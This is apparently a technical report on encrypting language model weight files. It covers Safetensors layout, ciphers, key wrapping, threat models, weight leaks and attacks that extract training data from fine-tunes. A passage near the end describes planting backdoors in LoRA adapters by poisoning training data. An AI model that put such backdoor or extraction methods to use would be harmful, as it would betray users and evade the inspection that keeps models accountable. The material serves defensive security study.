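# Encrypted file formats for distributing language model weights

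## How model weights are stored and loaded, and the cryptography used on them

An encrypted weight format stores the learned numbers of a neural network as ciphertext, so that a person who copies the file cannot run the model without a key. Such formats matter to developers of private language models when a model has to leave their own machines, for instance when a hospital wants to run it in its own data centre or when the developer rents servers from a cloud company. Anyone who has an ordinary weight file and knows the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers, which is public for any model derived from an openly published one) can run the model, copy it, resell it or train it further.

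Encrypted formats apply standard cryptography to the weight files that machine-learning software already uses. They usually also rely on a service that releases keys only under certain conditions. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes an extension of the popular Safetensors format that encrypts each array of weights in a file separately.

### Weights and fine-tuning

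A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses multiplication and addition to combine them with its weights, which are numbers set during training. Programs group the weights into named arrays called tensors, such as a matrix from a single layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, has 399 tensors and takes up roughly 16 GB at two bytes per weight.

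Few organisations train a model of that size from scratch. Most fine-tune an openly published base model, such as one from the Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek families, by continuing its training on their own data. Zhu and colleagues give healthcare, law and finance as typical fields for fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes the values in the model's tensors but not the tensors' names or shapes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the base matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. The developer can ship B and A as a small adapter file, or add their product to W and ship the whole model. In both cases, only the difference from the publicly available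 base model is private.

### From the developer to the accelerator

The training program writes the tensors to one or more files. The developer uploads the files to a repository, often the Hugging Face Hub, and the customer's server downloads them to its disk. A serving framework (software, such as vLLM, that uses a model to answer requests) loads the weights into main memory and then into the memory of an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which does the arithmetic.

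*InstantInfer* (2026) describes a traditional start-up procedure in which the system reads one tensor at a time from disk into main memory, then copies it to the GPU. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up delays in vLLM, reports the same two steps for Safetensors, which is vLLM's default. Some loaders skip main memory. Tensorizer, a format from the cloud company CoreWeave, can load tensors directly onto the GPU, and in the vLLM study it loaded models in roughly 53–60% of the time Safetensors took.

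An unencrypted model leaves readable copies in the repository, on the disk, often in main memory, and on the accelerator, and a thief can steal the model by copying any one of them.

### Inside a Safetensors file

Hugging Face, the company behind the Hub, introduced Safetensors in 2022. The current specification, in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, divides a file into three parts:

- The first 8 bytes hold a whole number N, the length of the header.
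- The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. For each tensor it lists the name, the number type, the shape, and two byte offsets marking where the tensor's data begins and ends.
- Everything after that is raw tensor data.

The documentation page Hugging Face's *Safetensors* has an example small enough to work through by hand: a model with two tensors, "embedding" (2 × 2) and "attention" (2 × 3). Each number is a 32-bit float and takes 4 bytes. The library's source file, Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, sorts tensors by number type, widest first, and then by name, so "attention" goes first. The header then reads as follows (the line break is only for legibility):

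```
{"attention":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},
"embedding":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[24,40]}}
```

That is 130 characters. The library pads the header with spaces to a multiple of 8, which makes 136, and the complete file looks like this:

| Bytes in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 136 |
| 8–143 | The header, with six spaces at its end |
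| 144–167 | "attention": six numbers, 24 bytes |
| 168–183 | "embedding": four numbers, 16 bytes |

Offsets count from the start of the data part, and the second offset points just past the tensor's last byte. The size of "attention" is therefore 24 − 0 = 24 bytes, which must equal 2 × 3 × 4. The library checks this for every tensor. It also checks that each tensor begins where the previous one ended, and that the final offset, the header and the 8-byte prefix add up to the file's length (40 + 136 + 8 = 184). A file with a gap fails. Hugging Face prohibits gaps because they would allow polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once.

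The header may also contain one special entry, `__metadata__`, for free-form notes. Its values must be text strings, so structured data has to be encoded as text. In the GPT-2 file on the Hub, the entry holds only a note that the tensors are in the format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. CryptoTensors stores its encryption data in this entry.

On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face transferred Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which belongs to the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and repository and governs the project, while two Hugging Face maintainers still lead the daily work. The move did not change the file format. Patry, Georges and De Kok, who are listed as the Python package's authors, released version 0.8.0 on 9 June 2026 and a second release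 candidate for 0.9.0 on 24 September.

### Lazy loading and memory mapping

Suppose a program needs only the "embedding" tensor. It reads the first 8 bytes, which give the header's length as 136 bytes, then reads the header and finds the offsets 24 and 40. It adds 144, where the data begins, to each offset and reads bytes 168 to 183, without reading the "attention" tensor. Reading a tensor from the file only when the program needs it is called lazy loading.

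Reading only part of a 184-byte file has no benefit, but real files are larger. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from the header of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The tensor "h.10.ln_1.weight" has 768 numbers and runs from offset 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. A program can read those 3,072 bytes without reading the rest of the file, which is about 548 MB. This also works over a network, because a web server will send any byte range on request. The Hugging Face Hub reads headers this way to display a model's size and number types without downloading its weights.

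Lazy loading helps most when a model is split across several accelerators, because each can read just the portion it needs. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds this way, compared with ten minutes from ordinary PyTorch files.

Memory mapping lets a program address a file as if it were already in memory, without loading any weights up front. According to *Bare-Metal Tensor Virtualization* (2026), the first access to a weight triggers a page fault, an interruption in which the operating system fetches the missing piece of the file from disk into main memory before the program continues. A tensor in the program is little more than a pointer into the operating system's cached copy of the file.

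Developers call this "zero-copy" loading, though Hugging Face acknowledges that no machine-learning format is really zero-copy, because the data has to get from disk to memory. If the file is already in the system's cache, a program running on the CPU can use it without another copy, but a GPU always needs one. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) likewise notes that in PyTorch, moving a memory-mapped tensor to an accelerator remains a separate operation. Loading directly onto accelerators was on the Safetensors roadmap in April 2026.

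Encryption interferes with both lazy loading and memory mapping. Lazy loading needs a readable header. Zhu and colleagues object to encrypting whole files because the loader would have to decrypt everything before it could find anything. Memory mapping needs the bytes on disk to be the weights themselves. If a mapped page contains ciphertext, a program must decrypt it into another piece of memory before the weights can be used.

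### GGUF and pickle

GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and of ggml, the library beneath it. Like Safetensors, it separates the description of the tensors from their data and permits memory mapping. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, also requires the file to contain all the information needed to load the model, which Safetensors does not. GGUF's metadata entries therefore have types (whole numbers, true-or-false values, lists) and describe the architecture as well as the tensors. Each tensor starts at a multiple of a fixed alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the file specifies another.

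GGUF also supports many number types for quantized weights, which use fewer bits each, often about four, but lose some precision. Developers commonly publish models in Safetensors, and users convert them to GGUF for local use, as in the experiments in *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025). Anyone who obtains a single readable Safetensors file can therefore make copies in other formats.

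Pickle, which is older than Safetensors and GGUF, is Python's general method for saving objects, and PyTorch adopted it for weights. *DITTO* (2026) classes Safetensors and GGUF as data-based formats and pickle as code-based. A pickle file contains instructions that a small interpreter inside Python executes to rebuild the saved objects. Those instructions can call other Python functions, so an attacker can write a file that runs a program of their choice as soon as someone loads it.

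Safetensors has replaced pickle by some measures but not others. *ZipLLM* (2025) found that Safetensors and GGUF together made up over 90% of the storage on Hugging Face that year. But *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) puts the share of models that have adopted Safetensors at only 6.6%, and *PickleBall* (2025) counted more than 400 million monthly downloads of models available only as pickle. These figures probably differ because the large recent models use the newer formats, while many small or old ones never switched. Safetensors is the format that an encryption scheme for large language models has to work with.

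### What "safe" means in Safetensors

Hugging Face uses "safe" in the name Safetensors to mean only that a user can load a file from an unknown source and expect it not to run arbitrary code. The format meets this definition because a file contains only a description and numbers. To guard against files built to exhaust a computer's memory, the format also limits the header to 100 MB and forbids overlapping tensors, so loading a file should never take more memory than the file's size.

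The guarantee applies only to the weight file. Many repositories ship Python code with the weights, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* examines the risk that this code runs during loading, whatever format the weights are in.

The safetensors format does not keep anything secret, and its header gives the position of every weight. It also cannot enforce a licence. A developer can write licence terms into `__metadata__`, and GGUF has a standard field for the licence, but these are text, and a loader that ignores them works just as well.

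The specification also provides no way to prove a file's origin. It has no place for a signature or a checksum, and the library checks only that the header is consistent with itself and with the file's length. If someone replaces a few thousand weights, the file still loads without an error, even if the new values are not valid numbers.

### Authenticated encryption, signatures and wrapped keys

Three standard tools fill these gaps. The first is authenticated encryption, which hides data and reveals any change to it. A widely used method is AES-GCM, which combines the AES cipher with Galois/Counter Mode (GCM). It takes the data, a secret key (often 256 random bits) and an initialization vector (IV), a short value that is normally 96 bits long. The IV need not be secret, but it must be different for every message encrypted under the same key. AES-GCM produces ciphertext of the same length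 as the data, plus a short authentication tag. The recipient's software uses the key to compute the tag again. If even one bit of the ciphertext has changed, the two tags will almost certainly differ, and the software will reject the data.

NIST's *Proposal to Revise SP 800-38D* (2023), from the US standards agency responsible for GCM, warns that its security depends strongly on IVs that do not repeat and on the length of the tag. The reason for the first condition is easy to see. GCM derives a stream of pseudorandom bits S from the key and the IV, and combines it with the plaintext P by exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that undoes itself when repeated:

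C = P ⊕ S

If a developer encrypts two tensors with the same key and IV, and fine-tuning has left the first identical to its counterpart in the public base model, an attacker can recover the private second tensor, up to the length of the first. The attacker gets P₁ by downloading the base model, computes the keystream S = C₁ ⊕ P₁, and then computes P₂ = C₂ ⊕ S. Fine-tuned models are unusually vulnerable to this mistake because so much of their content may already be public.

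A shorter authentication tag is easier to forge by guessing. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST announced that the revised standard will drop tags shorter than 96 bits and asked whether two sizes, 96 and 128 bits, would be enough.

A digital signature can show a third party who made a file. An authentication tag cannot, because anyone with the key to check it can also produce it. The developer signs the data with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. Nobody can produce a new signature without the private key, but the verifier needs to be sure that the public key belongs to the developer. Signing does not encrypt the data, so it suits a header that has to stay readable.

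Wrapping means encrypting one key with another. If each tensor has its own random data key, a model like Qwen3-8B needs 399 keys, and sending them separately would be tedious and risky. The developer instead encrypts every data key with one master key and stores the wrapped data keys in the file, where they are useless to anyone without the master key. The developer then has to send only the master key to the customer securely.

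### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, describes data as at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a computer is processing it. A model file is at rest on the Hub or a customer's disk, and in transit during upload and download. The weights are in use once they are in main memory or on an accelerator and the model is answering requests.

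Encryption at rest and in transit is routine, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls data in use the new frontier. But the usual tools do little to protect weights from the recipient. An encrypted web connection ends at the customer's server, which receives the plain file. With an encrypted weight format, the file stays the same ciphertext through upload, storage and download, no matter who runs the machines, until a program obtains the key.

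To run the model, the processor ordinarily needs the decrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on ciphertext, would avoid this, but Zhu and colleagues note that with it, even a model with about 100 million weights, a small fraction of the number in Qwen3-8B, takes several minutes for one pass through its layers. In practice, the weights stay decrypted in memory while the model runs, and preventing the machine's own operator from reading them requires special hardware called a trusted execution environment.

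## Why protect fine-tuned weights, and against whom

A developer who encrypts a model has to manage keys, run a service and perhaps rent special hardware. The case for doing so has four premises, some with stronger evidence than others: fine-tuned weights are expensive to produce, they can reveal the data used to train them, nobody can recall a copied file, and a contract can forbid copying but not prevent it.

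### What a copy is worth

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it from stolen weights. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments).

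Those figures are for models trained from scratch, and a fine-tune costs far less. Much of a fine-tune's value lies in its training examples. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes fine-tuning datasets as small but valuable, and typically produced by hand. A rival who copies a medical model benefits from the answers doctors wrote to train it without paying for them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

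The commercial value of a stolen model probably fades quickly. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Patient records in the training data stay sensitive for longer.

### What weights reveal about their training data

A model fine-tuned on medical records can reveal them. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, on 378,035 clinical notes about 26,948 patients. They then gave it what a billing clerk or a relative might know about a patient (name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor's name and practice location) and had it write a note. In 95.9% of cases, the note contained passages copied word for word from that patient's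 real notes. The generated notes also revealed diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they distinguished patients with an abortion on record from those without at 0.91, and patients with HIV from those without at 0.82.

Some of this is less alarming because about 36% of the overlapping text was template wording, and an attacker who knew only public facts, such as age and occupation, learned almost nothing. The notes also still contained details that identified the patients, and the researchers chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to measure the worst case.

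Results for other data are milder. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount of extractable personal data in models with 8 to 12 billion weights, unlike in models with fewer than four billion. Ronaghi and colleagues' model falls within the larger range and leaked heavily, so size alone does not predict the risk. Clinical notes may leak more because doctors copy text from one visit's note into the next, and models tend to memorise repeated text. But the same 2026 paper found that frequency poorly predicted which personal details a model memorised, so this explanation is uncertain.

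Ronaghi and colleagues only prompted their model, but an attacker who has the weights can also train it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models, each with at most about four billion weights, to link names with email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email. Further training on Wikipedia text made the models worse at recalling the addresses. The attacker then has the model guess addresses for a list of names and fine-tunes it on the guesses to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the attack requires no true addresses. This raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a control experiment, the same adapters raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses, but did not improve it in a matched model that had not. The attack was much less effective when the pairings of names and addresses were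 random, and after a procedure designed to make the model forget the pairings.

Another approach starts from the difference between two sets of weights, the public base model θ₀ and the fine-tuned model θ₁. Training the base model on a text x would move its weights in some direction u(x). Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a large public corpus for a set B of texts whose combined effect points as far as possible from the base model towards the fine-tuned one:

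maximise Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over all x in B

The attack selects texts one at a time and labels them with the fine-tuned model. It was used to select 1,000 Wikipedia passages for a model that sorts news articles into four classes. A new model trained on those passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. On a task with 14 classes, the method reached only 60%, compared with 88% for the real data. The selected passages had a similar effect to the real data but did not resemble it much. Their measured distance from it was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. The attack therefore threatens the developer's investment more than the privacy of people in the data.

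Finding out what a model was trained on is easier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same random web text. It averages the difference between their activations (the intermediate numbers that a layer produces) at each of the first few tokens, then adds a scaled copy of that difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text. The output then resembles the fine-tuning data. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a cake recipe. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

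Small adapter files also carry traces of their training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 LoRA adapters on 18 public datasets. A classifier that used only summary statistics of the weights matched every adapter to its dataset, but the classifier's training examples included another adapter trained on the same dataset. For datasets absent from those examples, it identified the correct field (medicine, code, mathematics and so on) 42% of the time. With so few datasets, that is not clearly better than the 20% expected by chance.

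### Leaks that nobody could undo

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, copies spread by torrent, a file-sharing method that needs no central server. Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy.

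The second well-known leak is closer to the situation of a developer with a private fine-tune. In January 2024, a model called Miqu-1-70B attracted attention on 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best open model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that it was an old model the company had trained from Meta's openly published Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" leaked it.

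Companies that host models for others are also targets. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, criminals stole billing information and login credentials for users and programs. In the second, they broke into a cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among the material they accessed, but does not specify whether they took any weights.

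Neither Meta's approval process nor Mistral's choice of customers prevented a leak. A contract can deter a company that has a reputation to lose, and it gives the developer grounds to sue. But the developer has to find out who leaked the file, and winning in court does not delete the copies. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) states that developers have no technical way to enforce a contract once the weights leave their data centre. The article covers a product launch by OPAQUE, which sells a remedy, but the Mistral case supports the point.

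These leaks are a small part of the threat. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. The experts it interviewed disagreed about many of them but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND's analysis concerns the largest models, whose weights take up terabytes and usually stay on the developer's servers, where large transfers are easier to notice. A developer who distributes a smaller fine-tune, such as one of the 16 GB Qwen3-8B, has neither advantage, because the file fits on a USB stick and is already on someone else's computer.

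### Four adversaries

A thief may copy the file from a repository, a disk or a backup without getting the decryption keys. Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors to protect against this attacker, who they assume can inspect the file and try to reverse-engineer it. They also assume that the key broker, the service that checks conditions and releases keys, is trustworthy, and they don't address how to protect the broker or key delivery.

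A recipient without a licence also has the file, but tries to get a key from the broker as a customer would. This might be a former customer whose licence has expired, or someone using a stolen login. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on the policy (the machine-readable conditions for releasing a key) and on whether the broker can verify the requester's identity. Credential thefts like the one at Fireworks make that verification hard.

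A licensed customer who wants to keep a copy passes every check. If the protection is only software, the loader decrypts the weights into memory on the customer's computer, and the customer can then save them as an ordinary Safetensors file. CryptoTensors on its own is only software and needs just a Python environment. Having the loader check a policy does not help much, because the customer controls the loader. The person who leaked Mistral's model worked for a licensed customer. Encryption would have made that leak harder, since uploading the file as received would have published only ciphertext, but it would not have stopped an employee willing to extract the weights first.

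The operator of the machine, such as an administrator at a cloud company, can copy the weights without a licence or a key by waiting until the customer has loaded the model and then reading them from memory. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, lists the layers of software that can read a program's memory: the operating system, the hypervisor (which divides one server into several virtual machines) and the provider's administrative tools. An intruder who takes over any of these layers gains the same access as the operator. If a hospital runs a model in its own data centre, the hospital is both the customer and the operator.

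Trusted execution environments are meant to keep the weights hidden from both the customer and the operator while the model runs. The key broker can also withhold a key from any machine that does not prove it has such an environment.

| Adversary | File encryption | Key-release policy | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with only the file | Stops | Not needed | Not needed |
| Recipient without a licence | Stops until a key arrives | Stops, if the broker identifies the requester correctly | Restricts a wrongly released key to approved machines |
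| Licensed customer who wants a copy | Does not stop | Does not stop on its own | Stops, barring attacks on the hardware |
| Operator of the machine | Protects the stored file only | Helps only by requiring trusted hardware | Stops, barring attacks on the hardware |

The entries assume that the key broker is honest and that nobody has broken into it. An attacker who controls the broker can release keys to anyone.

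### If the base model is public

Encrypting a model built on Llama or Qwen protects only what the developer added, because anyone can download the base model, which supplies most of its knowledge. If a fine-tune barely improves on its base model, encrypting it has little value, and a competitor with similar data can reproduce the result without stealing anything.

Customers pay for what the developer adds through fine-tuning, and that addition is where the private data went. The public base model helps an attacker isolate it. Morris and colleagues and the activation method both need the base model for comparison, because without it neither could separate what fine-tuning added from what was already in the base model. A developer who wants to hide the difference therefore has to keep the fine-tuned weights secret, even though the architecture and original weights are public.

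### Imitation through outputs

More seriously, an attacker may not need the file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's public interface to recover only the final layer of two of its models, for under $20. Later work has aimed at the training data and the model's abilities.

Li and Wang's attacker sees only a fine-tuned model's answers and token probabilities, and knows part of the question or the answer in each training example. As the fine-tuned model generates text, the attacker compares it with a base model and, where the two differ, favours the continuation that looks more like the fine-tuning data. The attacker then trains a rival model on the recovered examples. In these retraining attacks, the method improved on two earlier ones by about 9% and 12%. It works better when the attacker knows the true base model, as is often the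 case with fine-tunes of open models. Thirteen of the 14 model services that Li and Wang examined provided token probabilities or planned to. Their study covers full fine-tuning but not LoRA.

Rane found that generated text alone revealed the field of an unfamiliar training dataset in 64% of cases, compared with 42% for weight statistics. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, can also pass on training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes distillation as an indirect form of data extraction.

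Encrypting the files does not prevent any of this. A licensed customer is especially well placed to do it, because a developer can limit and monitor queries to its own servers but has much less control over a model on the customer's machine. Trusted hardware does not change that, since its purpose is to let the model answer queries.

Imitating a model still takes many queries and another training run, and it produces only an approximation, whereas a thief who copies the file has the exact model and can use it immediately. Several of the attacks on training data also require the weights, or at least more control than a hosted service usually gives. Li, Chen and colleagues' attack requires fine-tuning the model. The attack in *Extracting alignment data in open models* prompts a model with the special markers that open a turn in a chat, and works only where the attacker can enter those markers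 freely. A thief with only an encrypted file cannot run the model, and so cannot use even the simple prompts that exposed patients' notes.

### Inspection by outsiders

Encryption also blocks people who have good reasons to inspect the weights. An adapter can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker can reliably plant one by poisoning the training data, and observes that users often merge downloaded adapters into their models after no more than a quick check. The paper studies detecting the backdoor by probing the model's behaviour and by scanning its weights, but nobody can scan weights while they are encrypted. A digital signature does not solve this, because it does not show what the model will do.

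Testing a model only by chatting with it misses much of what it learned in fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, AI agents tried to identify what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. Agents given the activation differences were more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. These fine-tunes were deliberately narrow, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary ones.

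The objection that encryption prevents inspection is strongest for models that would otherwise be public. A private model was never open to general inspection, and its developer can give an auditor a key. A customer who receives the key in software can examine the weights directly. If trusted hardware hides the weights even from the customer, inspection requires the developer's permission, and a developer with something to conceal, such as training data it had no right to use, has a strong reason to refuse. The file format cannot provide an independent audit, but regulators or buyers could make one a condition of sale.

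### Watermarks and computing on encrypted weights

Watermarking hides an identifying pattern in a model's weights or behaviour. It can help a developer prove ownership, and a different mark for each customer could show who leaked a file. But as Zhu and colleagues point out, it cannot prevent anyone from using or redistributing the model. According to Mensch, the leaked Mistral model was watermarked, and it spread anyway. A watermark is still a useful addition to encryption because it remains after a customer decrypts the weights.

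Homomorphic encryption could in principle protect the weights from the licensed customer and the machine operator, but each pass through even a small model takes minutes, and a language model normally needs one for every token it generates. At three minutes a pass, a 200-token answer would take ten hours. Homomorphic encryption also cannot efficiently compute some of the functions between a language model's matrix multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions.

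In secure multi-party computation, several computers run the model together without revealing their private inputs to one another. The developer could supply the weights and the customer could supply the question. Zhu and colleagues consider this method difficult to scale to large language models because it requires so much computation and communication. The developer's side would also have to take part in every answer, so the customer could not run the model alone in its own data centre, as it can with an encrypted file and a key.

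## Encrypting disks, files, chunks or tensors

A developer can encrypt weights at four levels: the disk that holds the file, the file as a whole, fixed-size chunks of the tensor data, or each tensor separately. All four prevent a thief without the key from reading the weights, but they differ in how much a loader has to decrypt to reach one part of the model, how much the ciphertext leaves visible, and whether existing software can still open the file.

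Suppose a 60 GB model has 60 layers of 1 GB each, and a loader needs only one layer because other machines will run the rest. The loader would read the header and then 1 GB of data from an ordinary Safetensors file.

| Level | Data decrypted for one layer | Visible without the key | Ordinary loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk volume | 1 GB, in small blocks | Size of the volume | Works once the volume is open |
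| Whole file | Usually all 60 GB | Length of the file | Cannot open the file |
| Chunk | 1 GB, in about 480 chunks of 2 MiB | Tensor names, shapes and number types | Needs a loader for the new format |
| Tensor | 1 GB | Tensor names, shapes and number types | Opens the file but reads noise |

### Disks and container images

An encrypted volume is a disk, or a large file that acts as one, whose contents the operating system decrypts as programs read them. The loader reads a range of bytes from what looks like a normal Safetensors file and never handles a key. Volume encryption is the only one of the four levels that preserves memory mapping, because the operating system fills each page with decrypted weights.

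Encrypted file systems do the same for individual files. *File Format* describes the layout of gocryptfs files, in which every block of up to 4,096 bytes has its own 16-byte IV and 16-byte authentication tag. These add 0.78% to the file size, or about 470 MB for the 60 GB model. Reading one layer requires decrypting only about 244,000 blocks.

Decryption is less selective with a container image, which packages a program with the files it needs. When container software unpacks an encrypted image, it generally decrypts all 60 GB before the loader starts.

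With disk encryption, anyone who can read files on the unlocked volume can copy the model as unencrypted Safetensors files. On an ordinary server, this includes the administrator. Disk encryption therefore protects the weights from the administrator only if a trusted execution environment unlocks the volume and keeps the decrypted contents in its own memory.

### Whole files

The game engine company Unity documents whole-file encryption for Sentis, its library for running neural networks inside games. The sample code in *Encrypt a model* writes a random IV to the file and then sends the entire model through an AES encryption stream, which hides the model's description as well as its weights. To load the model, the program reads the IV and passes a decrypting stream to Unity's model loader.

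Microsoft's *Use encrypted models with Windows ML* applies a similar approach to models in ONNX, a format that stores a model's structure together with its weights. The tutorial encrypts SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition model, then decrypts it into memory and loads it from there. Zhu and colleagues list Windows ML among the systems that support encrypted models, but Microsoft says that the Windows ML programming interface provides no encryption service. The tutorial uses a general Windows encryption library instead. The same program creates and uses the key, so the tutorial doesn't cover how to deliver a key to a customer. Microsoft's *LearningModel.LoadFromStream Method* notes that newer interfaces have superseded this one, which dates from 2018.

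Neither method was built for large language models. Microsoft's sample holds the ciphertext, the decrypted model and a second decrypted copy in memory at once, so a 60 GB model would take up 180 GB. Unity warns that some stream types may not support models over 2 GB.

An ordinary loader cannot open such a file. If a developer encrypted a Safetensors file this way, the loader would read the first 8 bytes, which now look random, as the header's length. That number would almost certainly exceed the format's 100 MB header limit, so the loader would reject the file.

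The loss of lazy loading is partly a matter of software design. Both samples use AES in a mode called cipher block chaining (CBC), Unity's by default. CBC recovers each 16-byte block of plaintext P from just two blocks of ciphertext C, where D is AES decryption:

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

A purpose-built loader could decrypt the header, find the layer and jump straight to it. Developers often publish a large model as separate files of a few gigabytes each, which also helps because a loader can ignore the other files once it has identified the one that contains the layer.

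CBC has no authentication tag, and neither sample adds one. By the formula, an attacker who flips one bit of Cᵢ₋₁ flips the same bit of Pᵢ and scrambles Pᵢ₋₁, which holds only eight weights at two bytes each. With no tag to check, the program would probably load the damaged model without reporting an error.

### Chunks

CoreWeave's Tensorizer leaves the description of the tensors readable and encrypts their data in chunks of up to 2 MiB. According to its *Tensor Encryption*, Tensorizer uses XSalsa20-Poly1305, an authenticated cipher that does the same job as AES-GCM. It stores the authentication tags apart from the data, so the ciphertext is as long as the weights and can be decrypted in place, without a second buffer. Each chunk is independent, so several processor cores can decrypt different chunks while the rest of the file downloads. CoreWeave reports up to 31 GiB per second on about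 26 cores.

Tensorizer offers two kinds of key. The recommended kind is 32 random bytes, which the developer has to save. The other is derived from a passphrase with Argon2id, an algorithm designed to make each guess slow and memory-intensive. The default setting takes about half a second and 256 MiB of memory, and the strongest preset about three seconds and 1 GiB. This slows an attacker down, but a weak passphrase can still be guessed. At half a second per guess, trying ten million common passwords takes 58 days on one processor and less than an hour and a half on a thousand.

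According to vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*, the framework can load Tensorizer files from a disk, a web server or cloud storage. When a developer saves a model with the `--keyfile` option, vLLM's example script encrypts the weights with a new random key and writes the key to the given path. The customer supplies the same option when loading the model. The equivalent setting in Python code is `encryption_keyfile`. The key is an ordinary file, so a thief who copies it along with the encrypted weights can decrypt the model. Zhu and colleagues criticise Tensorizer for this limited key management and its custom format, which other tools cannot read.

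Tensorizer's protection against tampering is also limited. It does not authenticate tensor names, shapes or number types, and according to its documentation, it cannot detect reordered or missing chunks. An attacker with write access but no key could break a model by swapping two chunks of a matrix, because each chunk would still pass its own check. The swap would not help the attacker read the weights.

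### Tensors

CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own data key and keeps the Safetensors header readable. Each encrypted tensor is as long as the original, so the header's offsets remain correct. To fetch one layer, the loader looks up that layer's tensors (11 per layer in the Qwen3 models), reads 1 GB and decrypts it.

Zhu and colleagues point out that an ordinary Safetensors loader can open such a file directly. But it loads ciphertext in place of weights, and the Safetensors checks don't detect the problem. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number type common in language models, one in 256 bit patterns represents infinity or an invalid number. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of ciphertext would therefore contain about 65,000 of them, and the model's output would be unusable.

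To run the model, the customer needs software that can decrypt it. A public package based on the paper CryptoTensors (2026) had its last listed release on 2 March 2026. According to its documentation, users who do not want to change their code can replace the normal safetensors package with a modified one under the same name. The file header is plain JSON, and only the data keys inside it are encrypted. The documentation describes the format this way but also says at one point that the "entire header is encrypted", which is wrong.

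### One tag per tensor or one per chunk

Loaders often need only part of a tensor. When a model is too large for one GPU, serving frameworks commonly split individual matrices so that each GPU holds a slice. Encryption makes a slice harder to check on its own, because an authentication tag covers everything encrypted in one operation.

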